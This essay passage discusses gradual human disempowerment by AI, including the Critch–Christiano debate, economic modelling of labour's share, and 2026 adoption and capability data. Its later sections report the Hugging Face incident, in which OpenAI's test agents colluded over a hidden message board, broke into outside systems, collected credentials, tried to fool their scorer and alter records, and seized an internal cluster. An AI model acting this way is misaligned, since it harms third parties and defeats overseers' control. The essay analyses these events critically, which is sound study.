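In the discussion under the post, Christiano objected that the story only works if the AI systems are misaligned. An aligned company would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, but its owners would eventually receive the proceeds. He asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running short, AI systems working for people would try as hard to secure them as the systems in the story try to build factories.

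Critch replied that the AI might give the warning and the board might ignore it. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first checks regularly that it is doing what the board wants. These checks slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board would like all companies to slow down, but none wants to do it alone. Critch saw this as a failure of bargaining, so he thought additional researchers would do more good by studying cooperation than alignment.

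Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he thought an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting from what they really want is a clear case of misalignment. Critch worried more about small errors adding up. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people care about, and the losses compounded, practically nothing would remain. The losses would compound this way only if nobody ever corrected an earlier mistake.

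The two also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people in a competitive economy. Christiano thinks it costs very little. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income, while one group saves 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the group's share of world wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. A simple calculation gives a smaller loss, about 31%. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the group's share is multiplied by 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69. At 3% growth a year, the economy would take more than 300 years to grow 10,000-fold.

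Critch thought the real advantage would come from cooperation between companies focused on production. He argued that companies can agree on a simple objective, such as making more goods, but struggle to agree on a complicated one, such as protecting human values. Christiano asked why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better with each other than their governments do, when a firm that gave its discoveries to foreign rivals would lose money. The exchange didn't produce a convincing example, and this seems to be the weakest part of Critch's case.

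Another commenter pointed out that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. They already regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If honest AI advisers told these governments' leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die, the governments would have the motive and the means to stop it. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a world takeover by a single power.

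### The argument in six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to society as a whole. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
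3. If the systems need people less, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. The systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system make others worse, as when companies use their money to change the law.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

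"Alignment" here means how far institutions and AI systems satisfy what people want. Explicit alignment is easy to see in an election, a strike or a boycott, but implicit alignment is easier to miss. People can buy coffee without voting for it because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and customers can pay mainly because somebody pays them to work. A dictator who ignores public opinion still needs soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this kind of influence because they have never lived without it.

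The third claim is the hardest to establish. Pensioners can vote in democracies even though most do no paid work, which suggests that political rights can outlast economic usefulness. But their countries still depend on other people's work, and nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a state needs hardly any of its citizens.

### How people could lose influence in the economy, culture and the state

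Kulveit and colleagues note that labour receives about 60% of American gross domestic product (GDP), a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. The economy therefore depends on people, who do most of the producing and largely decide what to produce. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, workers moved to more complex ones, but AI might be able to do those as well.

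Employers would have several reasons to switch to AI. They can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. They must also pay human workers a minimum wage, follow safety rules and make social security contributions, and AI has few equivalent costs. Automation could also speed up because people expect it. If students think AI will soon do most translation, fewer will train as translators, which will give companies more reason to use AI.

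The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed the people who believed it would tend to disappear. AI could remove this limit by creating content, passing it on and consuming it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their writing ended up in training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, would adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it isn't a clear example of culture escaping human control.

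States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and for officials who apply the law with some discretion. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could become less responsive in the same way. Strong institutions may survive such income if they are in place first, as in Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil.

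Automated security forces would remove another check, since human police officers and soldiers can refuse to attack their own communities. Governments might still feel they had to automate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a country that removed AI from its armed forces would be outmatched, so AI could gain authority without seizing it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may become richer but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

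| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Incomes may rise, but AI systems make most economic decisions | People can't afford enough food, land or energy |
| Culture | Human art flourishes but becomes marginal | AI-made content overrides people's judgement |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write and interpret laws | The state treats its citizens as a nuisance to manage |

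They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists make elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

Not every loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe. Under the stricter test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. If AI drafted most of a country's laws but voters could still end the practice, people there would not count as permanently disempowered.

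### Why one institution might not rescue another

The natural response to mass automation is for governments to tax AI companies and give everyone an income. This could keep people fed, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people would protect themselves economically by trusting the government more. The same could happen in culture, since a government that regulated AI-made content would gain power over what people see and hear.

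Institutions can also pass on harmful influence directly. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to sway governments and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same to make automation easier, then spend some of the extra money they earn from it on further lobbying.

These connections can also help people. If institutions start out fairly well aligned, as in the first claim, voters could use the state to protect workers, and workers could use their income to support campaigns. Whether the connections help or harm people overall depends on how strong each one is, which the paper doesn't measure.

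### If labour's share fell by one point a year

Suppose labour's share of American income starts at 60% and falls by one percentage point every year, which would be a sharp break with the past century. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the government taxes wages and all other income, including profits from AI, at the same rate. Wages would then provide more than half of tax revenue for the first ten years, 40% after 20 years, and none after 60.

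Tax rates change the timing considerably. If the government took 30% of wages but only 15% of other income, wages would bring in more revenue than other income until their share of income fell to a third, which would take nearly 27 years. If the rates were reversed, wages would provide less than half of revenue from the start. Real governments also tax sales and property, so these dates are only illustrations.

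Workers might not notice much for a long time, because a smaller share of a growing economy can still be a larger amount. The table sets total wages at 100 in the first year and shows how they change if the economy grows by 3% or 5% a year.

| Year | Labour's share | Total wages with 3% growth | Total wages with 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50% | 112 | 136 |
| 20 | 40% | 120 | 177 |
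| 30 | 30% | 121 | 216 |
| 40 | 20% | 109 | 235 |
| 50 | 10% | 73 | 191 |
| 60 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With 3% growth, total wages peak after 26 years, when they are 22% higher than at the start. With 5% growth, they more than double before peaking around year 40. Total wages could rise for most of someone's career while labour's share of the economy fell by more than half.

Kulveit and colleagues show a similar pattern in a simplified model based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can't do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. So rising wages wouldn't prove that people were keeping their economic influence.

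If the share of national income paid as wages fell by three percentage points a year, it would reach half in just over three years. At a quarter of a point a year, it would take 40 years. Cheaper AI, better robots and tax rules that made human workers more expensive than machines would speed up the decline. Licensing rules, new kinds of work and customers who prefer dealing with a person would slow it down. The share could also level off. If people were still needed for tasks that earned 20% of national income, wages would then grow with the economy.

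### What goals and slow adoption change

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require power-seeking AI. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which AI systems simply follow instructions. A financial firm does well with automated trading, so its rivals copy it. None of the early adopters feels disempowered, because AI is helping them win. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls. People start to see only afterwards that the AI systems have been pursuing imperfect measures of success, as in Part I of Christiano's account.

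Human influence could start to decline while AI is still used as a tool. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could gradually move further from what people want, even while people still do much of it.

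Goal-directed agents would let the loss of human influence go further than AI tools would. Managers at a company that uses AI tools keep some control because someone still has to decide what to do next. An agent can make those decisions instead, and a production web couldn't run without agents that do. If some agents also sought influence, they would have a reason to encourage people to delegate more and to resist attempts to take back control. Alignment would therefore make the loss of influence less dangerous, even if it didn't prevent it.

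Slow diffusion would delay gradual disempowerment. It would also ease competitive pressure on companies, as it would on countries, so boards would have less reason to stop meeting with the AI chief executive. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that people gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. He put most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, but that timing would require industries to automate much faster than in the mixed case.

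If firms keep replacing people for as long as it is profitable, slow adoption could still reduce labour's share of income to the same low level as fast adoption, but several decades later. To prevent this, adoption would have to stop short of some essential work, or people would have to use the extra time to change the rules.

National averages could also be misleading. The production web needs only enough industries to supply one another, and these could automate while most of the economy still employed people. But construction and utilities might be among the slower industries to automate, because they involve a lot of physical work and regulation. That makes the scenario less plausible under slow diffusion, though it doesn't rule it out.

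A slow loss of influence is also harder to recognise. A one-point fall in labour's share could look like the effect of a recession or foreign competition, and after 30 years many people who remembered the old arrangements would have retired. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control before they have given up their authority. It suggests using forecasting methods and long-term studies to spot these losses, but says researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

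The general capabilities that drive the loss of human influence also make AI useful, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) expects much of the work of managing the risk to come after development, when society decides how to integrate AI and meet people's needs. Slow diffusion leaves more time for that work. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as monitoring human influence and taxing AI revenue, would be easiest to introduce while governments still need workers.

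### Objection: aligned AI would help people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so aligned AI might make better decisions and even give people more effective control over their situation. The post also asks whether society could deal with problems as they emerge.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that good advice to each person doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone. For example, several countries in an arms race could each have an excellent AI diplomat and still fail to agree on a treaty. One defender was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter. The answer matters a lot because the boards in Critch's scenario already know they are in a bad situation and lack only a way out.

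Defenders also ask whom the AI would be aligned to. A government's AI might serve the institution rather than voters or ministers, who would end up approving whatever it proposed. Sceptics find it hard to see why powerful people would allow this. If the AI obeyed a president instead, that president could become a dictator. That would be terrible, but it would be one person taking power from everyone else, and preventing it would require different safeguards.

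Slow diffusion makes this objection somewhat stronger. People could ask an AI adviser about government policy as soon as a developer released it, but replacing civil servants with AI would take years. People might therefore get the advice before most of the damage was done, though they would still have to act on it.

### Objection: people would own the AI

Falling wages need not make people poorer if they own shares in AI companies or receive money from the state. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP and labour income is about 60%, so other sources must already fund spending worth at least 10% of GDP. After 30 years in the example above, wages could fund spending worth at most 30% of GDP, and investments, borrowing or government payments would have to fund at least another 40%.

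Owning wealth at the start of an economic transformation doesn't guarantee influence at the end. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Sceptics answer that people could keep up by having AI systems invest for them. Defenders of the argument point out that the law keeps most people from investing in many private companies, possibly including the fastest-growing ones. But these rules would restrict AI systems as well, and they seem more likely to concentrate wealth among well-connected people than to transfer it to AI.

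Financial security is a bigger problem. People who lose their savings today can usually earn a wage, but those living entirely on dividends or state payments wouldn't have that fallback once the jobs were gone. They would need courts and governments to protect their property for the rest of their lives. A slow transition would give people more time to buy assets, but it wouldn't help those with nothing left to invest at the end of the month.

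### Objection: there would always be work for people

Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 20 houses in a day, while a person can write one report or inspect one house. Each house the AI inspects means five fewer reports, while each house the person inspects means only one fewer. It therefore makes sense for the person to inspect houses and the AI to write reports.

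Comparative advantage shows that a person can still do something useful, but not that they can live on the pay. If a person inspects one house a day and an AI inspects 20, nobody would pay the person more than a twentieth of what a day of the AI's time costs. The person could earn up to $200 a day if the AI costs $4,000, but only $2 if it costs $40. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while AI is scarce enough to be expensive. AI companies might also bid up the price of land and energy, raising people's living costs while their work became less valuable.

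People could lose most of their influence over the economy even if they still had enough to live on. Customers might still pay extra for a human nurse, teacher or musician, and in that case the price of AI wouldn't set the wages for those jobs. Slow diffusion could also keep wages up for longer, because businesses would have to pay to install AI and reorganise around it, even if the AI itself was cheap.

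### Objection: people would fight back

If people were starving while machines built more factories, a politician could presumably win an election by promising to stop the construction. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that gradual disempowerment scenarios include feedback that worsens the risks but omit feedback that would slow them. These scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, even though new technologies have often caused conflict.

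Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička thinks people will react both to what AI has done and to what they expect from it. Fear of AI could start a political movement before most jobs have disappeared, just as a bank can fail because customers believe it is about to. He calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity".

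Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument point to the British government, which still acts in the king's name although he has little say in what it does. A critic replied that kings didn't lose their power smoothly. Charles I was executed, rebels drove out James II, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those who didn't. This is a good objection to the idea that people would lose power quietly, but it doesn't show that they would win, since the monarchs fought back and lost.

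People would have a better chance of success if they acted early. In the labour-share example, a general strike after ten years would withdraw work worth half of national income, and the government would still need human soldiers and police to break it. After 50 years, a strike would withdraw only a tenth, and machines might be able to do the policing.

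## Agents and adoption in 2026

How long people have to protect their influence depends on how fast AI is spreading, which several surveys were measuring by late 2026. That year, AI agents broke into a company's computers although nobody had told them to. Adoption and agents' behaviour show how far 2026 resembled the mixed case.

### How many firms use AI

The most regular American measure of AI use by businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and asks each one to respond every 12 weeks for a year (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Since November 2025, it has asked whether the business used AI in any of its functions during the past two weeks.

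The share of businesses that told the U.S. Census Bureau they used AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the wording of its question, and the next two rounds gave 24.2% and 25.0%, the latter for the two weeks to 1 November. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that people used to call this AI. It is too early to tell whether the new name has affected the answers.

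Large firms are ahead in adopting AI. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, averaged over six rounds.

Adoption by this measure is not very slow. The overall figure rose by 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks, and at that rate three quarters of American firms would be using AI in about six years. But a firm counts as a user even if it only asks a chatbot to write an advertisement. Using more detailed questions covering November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Firms expected AI use to reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.8% in late July.

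Only about 10% of the businesses responded to those questions. That was still about 117,000 businesses, but the results could be wrong if firms interested in AI were more or less likely than others to respond.

Surveys of other groups report much higher adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms had adopted it. Both figures could be right, because large firms use AI more and employ more people, and some workers use it though their employer hasn't formally adopted it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had taken the bank's training programme for small businesses. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations.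 People who take a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

Agents have spread less widely than chatbots. In the same Goldman Sachs survey, 18% of the owners using AI had agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Large companies are moving faster. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

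### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good place to look for any early signs that agents will transform the economy, because programmers have used AI more intensively than almost anyone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

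Researchers studied three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents carry out a whole task on their own. Adopting all three had a very large effect on how much code developers wrote but a small effect on how much software they released.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with no adoption |
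|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare it for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

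A simplified version with one stage of production shows how strong this bottleneck is. If AI's contribution A and human effort H have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives output Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Starting from A = H = 1, where output is 1, doubling A alone raises output to 1.21, and increasing A without limit raises it only to 1.26. Any further gain requires more human effort or an AI system that can also do the human part.

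The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them, and the researchers can't tell which from the data.

The study could overstate an AI tool's effect if developers adopt the tool just when they start a busy project. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. A bigger limitation is that the data leave out much of the software companies write for their own use, where the benefits might be larger. Still, the study is strong evidence that even autonomous agents can greatly increase activity without changing final output nearly as much.

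### Why a billion users is not diffusion

ChatGPT seems to be a counterexample to slow adoption, since few products have reached so many people so quickly. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to figures that the Chinese technology site IT之家 collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute such numbers, but they argue that access isn't the same as diffusion, because organisations and laws may still have to change. A weekly user count doesn't measure those changes. It treats someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same as someone who has rebuilt a business around AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to work directly with farmers on advice about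 pesticides. OpenAI presumably does this because access alone isn't enough.

The distinction is harder to apply to agents. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI added agents called "dots" to its $20-a-month plan in December. A dot is always on and can act without a prompt. It can watch a user's email and calendar, browse the web on its own remote computer and, with permission, sign in to the user's accounts. The user has to confirm each payment. OpenAI switches dots on by default for large organisations on the Enterprise plan.

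More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, about one in twelve of its weekly users, and many of them may ignore their dots. But agents that work through existing email accounts and websites can do harm even if nobody reorganises their work around them. The number of places where an agent could make a damaging mistake may therefore grow as fast as access does, while the economic benefits arrive more slowly, through diffusion.

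### Capability did not grow slowly

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that task length doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase each year. By May, METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models.

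Scores on some individual tests rose even faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the setup that the foundation uses to compare models.

Progress looks less dramatic on a broader measure, the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored close to that trend. Progress in 2026 was therefore fast but fairly steady, and a large gain on one test doesn't mean that AI improved as much overall.

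The year therefore fits only half of the mixed case. Firms were slow to reorganise around AI, but the AI systems did not improve slowly. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, which predicts gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes that slow progress will give safety researchers time, because if a new generation of models arrives every few months, researchers have only a few months to find out what is wrong with the last one.

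### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could attack software, so that it could choose safeguards before releasing them. During the tests, it did not apply all the safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI built for internal use only.

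The test, called ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks. In each one, an agent had to find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden code, known as a flag. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have been impossible.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board in under a week, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

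| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI's security team begins to repair it |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt, agents in the restarted tests set up a new message board |
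| 10–13 July | Agents find login details that somebody had left exposed online, then break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI system has attacked it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, while agents gain control of an internal research cluster |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and makes the connection public |

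Within hours, many agents had obtained their flags by cheating. They had also read about the test online and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's automatic scorer would check how they got the flag. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this, rather than stealing answers, was the main motive for the attack. OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking up solutions. Greenblatt, in a summary of the investigation, lists finding solutions as a less common reason, along with getting credentials and equipment that the group could share. The attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

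The agents divided up the work. One sent out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and recruiter agents persuaded other agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed an interest in altering those records. About 7% of the records contained successful alterations, all small tests. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the scorer and only rarely tried to fool people.

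Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and data. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police. OpenAI adds that agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says its own products and customer data were unaffected.

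The independent investigation was narrow. The investigators, who took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they didn't study the earlier warning signs or most of the later attack on OpenAI itself. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Other agents broke into real systems during tests that year. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

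### Goals or negligence

In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stressed that the models had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do, and fairly cautiously. That may be true, but some agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. In the reasoning they wrote before acting, they described the attack as outside their task and probably unauthorised, but they went ahead with it.

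The agents easily meet the definition of goal-directed systems, since they worked for days towards an outcome and looked for ways around each obstacle. Some also showed signs of seeking influence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might help the group later. Others gave up their chance of a good score so that the group could learn something. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they thought it might be the last warning people get.

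A reader of that post proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and communicating or hiding information happened to help. This seems to best describe what most of the agents did. There is no evidence that they sought access to Hugging Face for anything beyond the test. But the explanation isn't very reassuring, because influence-seeking is dangerous precisely when it helps with ordinary goals, and even an agent with a harmless task could have a reason to break into someone's computers.

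Others put more of the blame on OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI had given very persistent models tasks that they might never solve, along with a lot of computing time and weaker safeguards than usual. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The investigators didn't test this claim, but if it is true, OpenAI already had a tool that could have raised the alarm.

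OpenAI was also slow to discover its own part in the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled because of the attack.

The two explanations are compatible, because the harm required both agents that kept going when they got stuck and a test that OpenAI had poorly isolated. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. The company's training methods therefore helped to create the behaviour that its security failed to contain. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

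Blocked tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble, as in the office experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. ExploitGym's agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way out as one of the causes. An approved way to report being stuck reduced shortcuts in the office experiments and would take little work to add, though agents that expect a better score from cheating might not use it.

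The incident also gives some support to the worry about shared models. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that were active on the message board during the main part of the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Most ran on the same research model. Agents from several unrelated developers might have been harder to recruit, but nobody has tested this.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that the researchers would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably stop it. The answers would help show how much developers can achieve by improving security without improving alignment.

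### Harm before any sale

OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of the attack, and no customer or employer had adopted it. OpenAI's agents could target Hugging Face because it was connected to the internet, whether or not it had adopted them. Slow adoption therefore gave Hugging Face no protection, and neither would rules for hospitals, banks or employers that use AI.

This case complicates the claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running thousands of agents on poorly isolated computers is a kind of deployment, even inside a laboratory, and that is a reasonable use of the word. But with this kind of deployment, the developer's own staff are the first people able to prevent the harm, and many of the outside institutions that slow adoption have no chance to intervene.

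The agents reached a limited amount of private data and Hugging Face's public services remained intact, so the incident was not a near-catastrophe. Many of its causes are common in ordinary security failures, such as exposed login details and warnings that didn't reach the right people. Companies know how to fix these without a breakthrough in alignment. OpenAI has since tightened its controls and delayed some training.

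However, the damage may have been small partly because the agents' goal was so narrow. They pursued Hugging Face less once they found nothing useful about the scorer, and many of their runs ended that weekend. Thieves or spies with the same access would have had reasons to stay. Ordinary repairs also have to keep pace with the agents. OpenAI closed one known route in early July and rebuilt the affected service, but agents had found new ways around its restrictions by 8 July. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

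Slow adoption can even leave victims less able to defend themselves. Hugging Face first noticed the attack using AI that sorts security alerts. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. A hospital or town council that had put off using AI would have found this much harder.

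## Resilience when the systems pursue goals

Hugging Face got through the July attack because it could detect the intruders and repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor want whole societies to be able to do the same, so resilience is central to the policies they propose in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Much of what they propose would also help against agents that go beyond their instructions, but some of their reasoning assumes that harm comes from people misusing a tool.

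### What the package contains

Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to keep disagreeing about AI, and they think measures against one risk can make another worse. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. They don't think probability estimates can settle which policies to choose. Car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players have a precise model of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither. So they prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions were wrong.

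One aim is to reduce uncertainty. Governments would fund research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, since the policy's proponents say strikingly little is known about this. Governments would also monitor AI's uses and failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help them make decisions.

The resilience measures fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI became much harder to control |
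|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Would still help |
| Building the capacity to respond | Technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers, AI literacy | Would still help |
| Preparing for particular harms | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Would still help |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Competition, open model releases, AI for defenders, several regulators instead of one | Might make things worse |

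Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue the measures in the last row cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can copy and run. If researchers later found that such a model sought influence, nobody could recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. It found large differences in developers' safety practices and no common standard for deciding when to release a model. Tiers would suit the mixed case better than a general rule for or against openness, though they would rely on tests that an influence-seeking model might pass.

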